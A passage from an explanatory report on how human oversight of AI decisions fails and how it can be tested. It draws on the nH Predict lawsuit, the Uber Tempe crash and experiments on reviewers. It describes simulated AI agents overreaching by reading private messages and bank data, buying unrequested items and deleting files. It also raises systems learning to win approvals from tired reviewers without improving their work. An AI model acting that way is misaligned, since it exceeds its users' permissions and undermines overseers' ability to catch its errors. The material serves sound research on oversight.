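Suppose the company that sold the model claims that 98 per cent of its flags are correct. The head of the benefits office therefore asks reviewers to reject no more than 2 per cent of flags, and considers this target in their appraisals. Of the office's 320 flags a day, 5 per cent, or 16, are wrong, but the target allows only about six rejections. Even if reviewers recognised all 16 wrong flags, they could reject only six of them within the target, and ten entitled households would lose their money every day.

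An attacker would find it hard to do as much damage as the target does. Someone who bribed one of the three reviewers to confirm everything would affect only the five or six wrong flags that reach that reviewer each day, and the reviewer might tell someone. The target affects all three reviewers and lasts until somebody withdraws it. Security software would have nothing to detect, because the target comes from a superior, and superiors have the highest privileges in Ditz and colleagues' data flow diagram.

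Besides moving the reviewers' criterion towards approval, the target may lead a reviewer who has already made her two rejections to confirm the next flag even when she is certain it is wrong. If she would lose her job for exceeding the limit, the pressure comes close to coercion. The office's figures would also seem to confirm the supplier's claim, because reviewers would now reject only 2 per cent of flags.

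### The alleged pressure on staff in the nH Predict case

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, concerns a target of this kind. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the country's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Some patients need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses an algorithm, nH Predict. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, the tool compares a patient with similar past patients to predict what care the patient will need and for how long.

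In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had pressured its staff to follow these predictions. According to STAT's summary of its investigation for the Online Journalism Awards, the overall target was to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not comply faced dismissal. Such a target leaves very little room for judgement. If the algorithm predicted 20 days for each of 50 patients, or 1,000 days in total, staff could grant only ten extra days among all 50, and one patient with a serious infection might need all ten.

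UnitedHealth disputes this account. The company told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations (Kelly, *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*). In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth Group denied every allegation that it did not expressly admit or otherwise answer. US Senator Blumenthal (2025), whose subcommittee investigated several insurers, wrote that they too said such tools did not have final authority over denials.

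The company's description of the tool and STAT's account of the pressure could both be true. An algorithm with no formal authority can still determine the outcome of most cases if an employer judges its staff by how closely they follow it. A clinician there may know that a patient needs another week and have the right to say so, but risk her job if she does. To find out whether this happened at naviHealth, a court would have to examine how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff, as well as the software.

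The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of this kind. Patients and the estates of deceased patients filed the suit in November 2023. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. Those claims depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as the insurer had said in writing they would.

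The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the nH Predict tool. The company objected to some of the plaintiffs' requests, arguing that they rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. The court left that question for later and did not require the company to disclose the tool's source code or data.

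The court has not yet decided the case. In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no ruling on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs may represent a wider class of patients.

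The available figures are consistent with the allegation but do not prove it. The March order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Other changes at the company in the same period could have contributed to the increase. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) later wrote that the disparities it found have persisted or grown.

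The most widely quoted number, a 90 per cent error rate, is based only on denials that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. With so few appeals, staff would also get little of the feedback they need to notice their mistakes.

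### Two reviewers for one decision

To avoid depending on one person's judgement, an organisation can require two reviewers. Suppose the benefits office stops a payment only if both reviewers confirm the flag, and each reviewer alone would catch half of the 16 wrong flags. The first reviewer misses 8. If the second judges those 8 files independently, she catches 4, and the other 4 wrong flags get through.

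The result changes if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved. Suppose she copies that approval 80 per cent of the time and judges the file herself in the other 20 per cent. The number of wrong flags they miss is:

- 16 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 7.2

The office now reviews every confirmed flag twice, but this saves less than one more household a day than a single review would. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the office. Copying the first reviewer's approval is tempting, however, because it is usually correct and checking it takes another four minutes.

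| Arrangement | Wrong flags missed per day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 |
| Two reviewers who judge independently | 4 |
| The second copies 80 per cent of the first's approvals | 7.2 |
| The same copying, and each reviewer's own catch rate falls to 40 per cent | 8.8 |
| No copying, but six of the wrong flags look correct on both screens | 6.4 |

Adding a second reviewer can make oversight worse by dividing responsibility. Neither reviewer may feel that the decision is hers, and each may take less care because she expects the other to find any mistake. If this lowers their catch rates from 50 to 40 per cent and the second reviewer still copies most of the first's approvals, together they miss 8.8 wrong flags, more than one careful reviewer would.

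Hiding the reviewers' answers from each other would stop the copying, but it wouldn't make their errors independent. Suppose the screen omits the decisive document in six of the 16 cases, and each reviewer catches 8 of the other 10. Each still catches half of the 16. Both miss all six hidden errors, plus an average of 0.4 of the other 10. The second reviewer would need different evidence to find the hidden errors, such as from a phone call to the claimant.

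Getting a second opinion would also lead reviewers to reject more correct flags. Under the earlier signal detection model, reviewers who caught half of the wrong flags also rejected about 7 correct ones a day. If either of two independent reviewers could reject a flag, that number would rise to about 14. The office might accept 7 more improper payments to protect 4 more households, but it would need far more staff time than it has.

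### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, describes both what the person behind the wheel did and what the company had decided beforehand.

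The automated system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the driver instead of braking hard to soften a collision. The driver was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

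The NTSB also named the company's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and the NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of it. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

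Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber combined the two jobs so that it could run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash and that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. It would have been much harder for the driver in Tempe to watch a television show with a colleague beside her, though the colleague might have been looking at the laptop at the wrong moment.

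The change also weakened Uber's supervision. The company encouraged drivers to report their own violations and those of their peers, but a driver working alone had no peer in the car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

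Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not give one system's commands priority over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber later solved both problems. At the time of the crash, the company had no safety division or formal safety plan, so no one had the specific job of asking what would happen if the driver looked away.

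### Who takes the blame?

M. C. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in such a position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, even if she had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her part in the failure is easier to see than the staffing decision made several months earlier.

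The Tempe driver fits this description only in part. She had a steering wheel, brakes and a clear view of the road, and she chose to watch a show, so some of the blame is hers. An inquiry that stopped there would turn her into a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB's inquiry went further. A reviewer in the benefits office under the 2 per cent limit fits better, because the log would show her name beside each wrong confirmation but not the limit that led to it.

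Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested when people feel responsible for a failure. The 274 participants each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. Whenever the drone ran into difficulty, such as bad weather, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it on a seven-point scale.

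People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. The overall effect was large. Converted to a standard measure, the test result implies that the number of available actions explains about 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked ratings. People with one action also felt that they had known less and had less influence over the crash. They decided faster and more accurately, as one would expect when the only action left was the right one. People with two actions did no better than people with six.

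Views of the AI system's responsibility differed by a statistically significant amount between people with one action and people with six, although the paper's abstract states that they did not change between groups. The difference was small, at about 4 per cent by the same measure. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice. But nobody could have prevented the crash in the tenth flight, and people who had several useless actions to choose from still felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. The mere appearance of a choice may have made them feel responsible. If so, an organisation could get reviewers to accept blame by giving them what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options. Faas and colleagues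 warn that designers may be tempted to do this.

The participants were not drone operators, and nothing happened to them if a drone crashed. Their ratings don't show who deserved the blame. The experiment also didn't test whether people who feel more responsible catch more errors, so an office shouldn't assume that a stronger sense of responsibility would improve its catch rate.

### What reviewers say they need

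An earlier study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), looked at what makes oversight a job that people can do well and want to do. The researchers held workshops with four groups of three people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better screen on paper.

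Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. One knew she was supposed to oversee the AI system but fell back into old habits because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam. Participants also disagreed about what they were responsible for, since the task had not made this clear. The same confusion could arise in the benefits office if nobody told the reviewers whether to repeat the model's work or look for its mistakes.

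The researchers identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of the role and its responsibilities
- insight into the AI system's abilities and the way it reaches decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other reviewers and with the AI system

Participants' goals affected how they felt about the work. One looked for answers that had received too many points and felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another in the same group looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience. The benefits office could similarly ask its reviewers to find households that are entitled to their money. That request would have little effect if their appraisals still rewarded clearing the queue and penalised rejections.

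Some of the participants' ideas would be risky in other workplaces. Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that reviewers would stop regrading everything. In the benefits office, this would remove the approval that protects each household. Participants also wanted to discuss odd cases with one another. They could learn a lot from this, but a two-person check would be less independent if the reviewers talked before deciding. Some participants wanted a human-like AI colleague, which Faas and colleagues note could increase bias.

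The workshops had only 12 participants, all aged 20 to 32, so they can suggest what reviewers need but not how common each need is. The researchers also did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors.

### Can training and selection fix the problem?

The failure of oversight in the Tempe crash is hard to explain by poor selection or training. Uber rejected applicants with poor recent driving records and trained the others for at least three weeks, including on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them crossing where they shouldn't. The driver had completed the programme, and the company had never reprimanded her. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the automated system as factors in the crash, so more of the same training would mostly have repeated what she already knew.

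The organisation isn't always at fault, however. Uber's rule against phones was clear, and drivers knew they could lose their jobs for breaking it. Some people will watch the road even when nobody checks on them, so it matters whom a company hires. Training also helps a reviewer who doesn't know the rules on seasonal income or where to report a bribe. It helps much less with the 2 per cent limit, because a better-trained reviewer could identify the households she was failing more precisely but would still be bound by the limit.

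After the crash, Uber required existing drivers to complete at least 30 more hours of training. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. But Uber also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so no one could tell from its later record which of these changes made the difference.

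The organisational explanation should come first, because managers set targets and staffing levels and also control hiring and training. The evidence for it is still limited, since Tempe was a single crash and the allegations about nH Predict remain unproven. An organisation therefore has to find out which explanation fits its own failures.

The benefits office could start by giving its three reviewers the same 16 wrong flags. If two of them caught 13 and 14 and the third caught 4, the office should look at the third reviewer's training, health and circumstances. If all three caught about 5, a shared cause would be more likely, such as the limit on rejections, the workload, the screen or a gap in everyone's training. The office could then lift the limit for two weeks and repeat the test with new cases of similar difficulty. If each reviewer now caught 12, they had probably been able to recognise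 the errors all along.

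## Which countermeasures work, and how is oversight tested?

An organisation can protect its computers, redesign its screens and add a second reviewer. It can also change which decisions reach a person, how the person makes them and what happens when the person is wrong. Some of these measures have had little effect, or even made things worse, when researchers tested them.

### Rules set in advance

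People who tire of approving every action might do better to set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of trip-related errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those requests: telephoning the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading bank transactions, and reading private messages.

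Participants in one group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

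| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (plausible range 8.1 to 32.1 points), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went ahead. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, and people in all three groups felt similarly in control.

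The rules protected people so poorly mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing that the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 36 of the assistant's 70 attempts to read bank transactions or messages succeeded. Participants didn't know what the assistant would try, so it was reasonable for them not to rule out access in advance.

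Even people who saw every action approved about 40 per cent of the overreach. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since they answered only 18 prompts. Some of the actions probably looked helpful. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant telephone the airport, but only 7 let it announce the trip publicly. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, so the 40 per cent includes actions that participants were happy to have done as well as mistakes. Participants also read on the consent screen that there were no right or wrong answers, and no real money or data was at stake.

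However, people did not always stick to their stated preferences. Participants in the standing-rules group received 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own initiative, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered or paid too little attention, but the experiment can't show which.

It also cannot show why people approved more overreach after setting rules, because the groups differed in when they decided, which actions they saw and how many prompts they answered. People who chose "never" received no later prompts in that category, so the remaining prompts went to less cautious people. This could explain part of the difference in approval rates, but not the difference in overreach blocked, because that measure includes everyone. The rules also covered broad categories, and narrower rules might have worked better.

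Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Among the initial participants, who were randomly assigned, the difference between using standing rules and approving each action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

The benefits office could use rules that specify what a reviewer must do. The rule "Never stop a payment while an unread document is waiting" would protect a claimant whose proof arrived overnight, even if every reviewer was tired, whereas "Take care when an unread document is waiting" would still depend on how careful the reviewer was.

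### Making reviewers think before they approve

When a decision has to remain with a person, cognitive forcing is meant to improve it by interrupting quick judgement. A system might prompt the reviewer for a reason before approval, impose a delay, or hide the AI's answer until she has recorded her own.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw the advice only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to request it.

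When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent and raised the share who found the right one from 8 to 27 per cent. People without AI found the right one 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong advice.

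Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but fell about 5 when it was right, though the second figure is a rough inference from rounded numbers. If the same happened in the benefits office, where 304 of 320 flags are correct, reviewers would spare three more wrongly flagged households a day but let about 15 more improper payments continue. A measure that helps with an unreliable system may therefore not suit one that is usually right.

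None of those designs asked for a reason, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final judgement, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

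People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions. In a model that adjusted for individual differences, the odds of an accurate judgement were lower with the assumption questions than with none. The paper recommends the assumption questions, but its results show only that they worked better than the "what if" questions, which participants considered more helpful.

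Results from medicine are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forms of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training on cognitive errors and how to counter them, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not help medical students.

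Changing the advice may be easier than changing how people respond to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave its advice as a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed unbiased. The benefits office could similarly replace "stop payment" with "declared income is lower than the March payslip".

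Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that no single measure is enough, because working with automation weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They want developers to ask reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their minds, and to group related actions so that people can judge them together. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and practice without AI, and to remove targets that discourage scrutiny.

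They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains a system on people's approvals, tired reviewers may teach it to produce plans that are easy to skim. The system would then get more approvals without making better plans.

Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the combined measures in a position paper and did not test them. They argue that breaks, rotation and planted errors can still help when a reviewer's judgement is poor, because these measures do not depend on that judgement at the moment of decision. A request for a reason does depend on it, since a tired reviewer can type "documents checked" 107 times a day.

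The benefits office also doesn't have time to ask for a reason for every flag. If it asked only about the 40 flags that could do the most harm, reviewers could spend an extra two minutes on each and still have 80 spare minutes a day.

### Reviewing by risk or by sample

Risk-based review gives more attention to the cases that seem most likely to be wrong or most harmful if wrong. This helps only if the ranking is good. In the earlier example, 6 of the 16 wrong flags were in the half that the office confirmed automatically.

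A random sample can reveal this problem. Suppose reviewers also spend eight minutes on each of 16 flags drawn at random from the 160 automatic confirmations, or 128 minutes a day. Over 20 working days, the office would automatically confirm 120 wrong flags and find only about 12 of them. The sample would protect few households directly, but the office would learn from finding 12 errors in 320 files that its ranking was letting wrong flags through. The sample has to be random because checking only files that already look doubtful can't show how many errors are among the others.

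### Making actions reversible

An organisation can also reduce the harm from errors that reviewers miss. In the benefits office, a confirmed flag could take effect after five working days instead of immediately. The office would tell the claimant why it planned to stop her payment, and would continue the payment if she sent proof in time that the flag was wrong. If reviewers miss four wrong flags a day and half of those claimants send proof in time, two more households a day would keep their money.

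The delay would also benefit people who aren't entitled to payments. If the office pays each claim monthly, on dates spread evenly over about 21 working days, almost a quarter of the correct stop orders would take effect too late to stop a payment. With about 300 correct orders a day, about 70 more improper payments would go out each day, and the office would have to try to recover them. The office could limit the delay to cases in which losing a payment would cause serious hardship.

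Yan suggests a similar approach for AI agents, in which a reversible action runs after a short countdown unless the user cancels it. The experiment didn't test this. A countdown would suit a calendar entry better than a public post, because deleting the post doesn't make people forget it. In the benefits office, too, a later repayment may not undo an eviction.

### Practice, rotation and protected channels

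Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. Each reviewer could assess two claims a week from scratch. At half an hour per claim, this would take 180 of the office's 800 spare minutes a week. If the office chose the claims at random from those the model hadn't flagged, the exercise would also help it find cases that the model misses. Reviewers would need to learn whether their assessments were right, or they might reinforce their mistakes.

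The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether a few months of using AI reduces skill at all, so they can't show how much practice would be enough. Two claims a week is just the number the office could manage.

Rotation addresses boredom and fatigue more directly. A reviewer who spent an hour on the telephone line would get a break from the flags and hear complaints that might not otherwise reach her. But each hour away means 15 fewer flags reviewed, and frequent moves could leave the office with nobody who knows the difficult cases well. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between doing the same task with AI and without it, which would combine rotation with practice.

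A rested and skilled reviewer may still be afraid to report a problem. A protected channel lets her object without going through the manager who set her targets, and the organisation promises not to punish her for it. Ditz and colleagues recommend secure whistleblowing channels as a defence against coercion, which could also help a reviewer who is allowed to reject only 2 per cent of flags. The channel needs an independent person with the authority to act and enough time to investigate complaints, including those that turn out to be mistaken.

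The number of reports is a poor test of the channel. An office that receives none may have no problems, or its reviewers may not trust the promise. If the legal unit overturns dozens of decisions in a year when nobody objects, distrust becomes a more likely explanation. The office could also send a test objection and measure how long it takes to get an answer from somebody who can change the decision.

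### Why override rates and review times mislead

Langer and colleagues list several ways to evaluate oversight: whether people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight protocol, and what the long-term results are. Following a protocol is easy to record, but a reviewer can open every document in the prescribed order and still overlook the one that matters. Long-term results matter most to claimants, but they take a long time to appear and may depend on who appeals.

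Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the system, but this rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. In the benefits office, someone who rejected 5 per cent of flags at random would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer but catch fewer than one of the 16 wrong flags a day. The rate may fall because reviewers have stopped looking or because the model has improved. It may rise because reviewers are more careful, because they distrust the model, or because the model has become worse.

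Review time is just as ambiguous. An experienced reviewer may settle a file in two minutes, while a distracted one may leave it open for ten. Staff who know that short reviews count against them can simply wait before clicking "confirm".

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. An organisation can use these patterns to decide when to investigate, but not to work out how many errors got through. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data in appraisals, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

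### Seeded errors

To measure a catch rate, an organisation needs cases with known answers. It can place known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained.

Airports have long used the same idea. Software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she caught it. Screeners usually detect about 80 to 90 per cent of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, an EU regulation requires screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

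The benefits office could make seeded errors from old cases in which the legal unit overturned a decision. It would change the names and dates, and make sure the payment system ignored any order resulting from a test. It would also need to include flags known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would have a perfect catch rate. With both kinds of case, the office could calculate sensitivity and criterion as well.

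Seeding may improve detection by making errors more common. If the office added 16 wrong flags a day, the share of flags that were wrong would rise from 5 to 9.5 per cent. In the earlier signal detection example, reviewers who wanted to be right as often as possible would catch 45 per cent of wrong flags instead of 32 per cent. Reviewing the extra cases would take 64 minutes a day. But the measured detection rate would apply only while the seeding continued, so an office that tested its reviewers for one month a year could overestimate how well they worked in the other eleven.

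### How certain is a catch rate?

Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors, or 75 per cent. Chance affects this result, since another 20 cases might have given 13 or 17. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for the true catch rate:

- [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

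| Seeded errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval | Wrong flags missed per day, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% | About 2 to 7.5 |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% | About 3 to 5 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% | 0 to 2.6 |

A test of 20 cases can reveal a collapse in the catch rate but not a moderate decline. If the true rate stayed at 75 per cent, reviewers would still catch 12 or fewer of 20 about one time in ten. An office that ordered retraining after every such result would often retrain people whose work hadn't changed. Reviewers who caught all 20 could still be missing two or three households a day.

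With two seeded errors per reviewer per day, the office would need almost seven weeks to collect 200 results in total. Collecting 200 for each reviewer would take 20 weeks, during which the model or the workload might change. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 errors are copies of ten old files, the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates. Adding more cases also can't show how well reviewers catch a kind of error that nobody thought to include.

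### Do reviewers just learn to spot the tests?

A catch rate means little if reviewers recognise the seeded errors by something other than the error itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 24 per cent to contain visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26 per cent to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34 per cent of the images. Such images are generally easier to detect than real threats, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find.

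Screeners who detect more inserted images also do better in a separate certification test, which suggests that the images are still useful for comparing screeners even if the percentage detected is too high. Better images can reduce the problem. Only 8 per cent of threats inserted into bags had a flaw or an unrealistic setting, compared with 65 per cent of those inserted among loose items in a tray. However, the researchers could count only the flaws that screeners consciously noticed, and screeners rarely see real bombs to compare the images with.

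In the benefits office, reviewers might recognise a test file by its odd claim number, or because several of them remember it. The office could occasionally ask reviewers to guess which of the day's files were tests. If they guessed no better than chance, the objection would be much weaker. The office could also have a specialist recheck a random sample of real confirmed flags. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of seeded errors but the sample suggested that they missed half of the real ones, the office should distrust the seeded result.

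### Testing the whole chain

A seeded error tests whether a reviewer recognises a problem and objects, but not whether anybody receives the objection, has the authority to act on it and can stop the system. If noticing, reporting, receiving, deciding and carrying out the decision each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently, all five would work only 59 per cent of the time.

An exercise can test the whole chain. Suppose the benefits office adds invented claimants to the live queue, all wrongly flagged because they have moved house. The exercise begins at 9.00. A reviewer notices the pattern at 10.30 and reports it ten minutes later, but the head of the office is in meetings and doesn't read the message until 14.00. She orders a pause at 14.20. The IT department carries it out by 15.00, then discovers that the pause stops new flags but leaves the old ones in the queue.

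Detection took an hour and a half of those six hours, and the message waited for more than twice as long. If this had been the real fault from the earlier example, in which 20 households lost their payments each day, about 15 would have lost theirs in that time. More training in recognising wrong flags would not have shortened the wait. A deputy with authority to pause the model might have shortened it, but the IT department would still have to fix the pause function.

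Such an exercise can show where a warning gets stuck, whether a stop function works and whether staff know whom to call, but not how often the chain would work. By the same Wilson formula, even ten successful exercises in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. Staff also watch more closely when they know about an exercise in advance, and a real attacker may depart from the script or act when the deputy is away.

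Surprise exercises are more realistic, but somebody might dismiss a genuine alarm as another test, or pause the model for so long that real work piles up. At least one person outside the chain therefore has to know about the exercise and be able to end it. The office should also vary the time and the fault, because a chain that works on a quiet Tuesday morning may fail on a Friday afternoon with one reviewer absent.

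## What does a complete threat model look like?

The benefits office can combine these methods in a single document that follows the four steps of threat modelling. All the figures for the office below, including the probabilities, are invented, and a real office would have to use its own.

### Who takes part

The analysis needs people from several parts of the agency and some from outside it, because each group knows about failures that the others can't see.

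| Participant | What the others may not know |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Which files take longer than four minutes, which fields are out of date and which checks they skip on busy days |
| Head of the office | Planned staff cuts, new targets and who may pause the model |
| IT and security staff | What each account can open or change, and whether anyone reads the logs |
| Legal unit | Why decisions fail on appeal |
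| Claimants' representatives | What happens to a household after a payment stops, and why people with good cases don't appeal |
| The model's supplier | Which data the model reads and when the next update is due |

An office is probably most likely to leave out the claimants' representatives. Ditz and colleagues call users' reports an important signal for oversight in many applications, and claimants can report things that no log contains. For example, the log may show that a household didn't appeal, while a representative knows that the letter arrived after the deadline.

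Reviewers may not want to describe the effect of a target in front of the manager who set it. Someone from outside the office could collect a written list of threats from each participant before the first meeting and remove the names. The group could then also compare the lists, as Rismani and colleagues recommend, although they did not test whether a mixed group finds more hazards.

The finished document will list the office's weaknesses, so the office has to limit who can read all of it. The representatives need to see the threats to claimants and the estimates behind them, but not the details of the login system.

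### Setting the scope

The group starts by listing three losses it wants to prevent: an entitled household loses its payment (a "wrong stop"), an improper payment continues, or an outsider reads private data. Rismani and colleagues point out that listing losses first can't force anyone to be thorough, but it makes an omission visible and open to challenge. A claimants' representative might object that the list ignores people who keep their money but spend weeks under suspicion. The group would then have to add that loss or record its reason for leaving it out.

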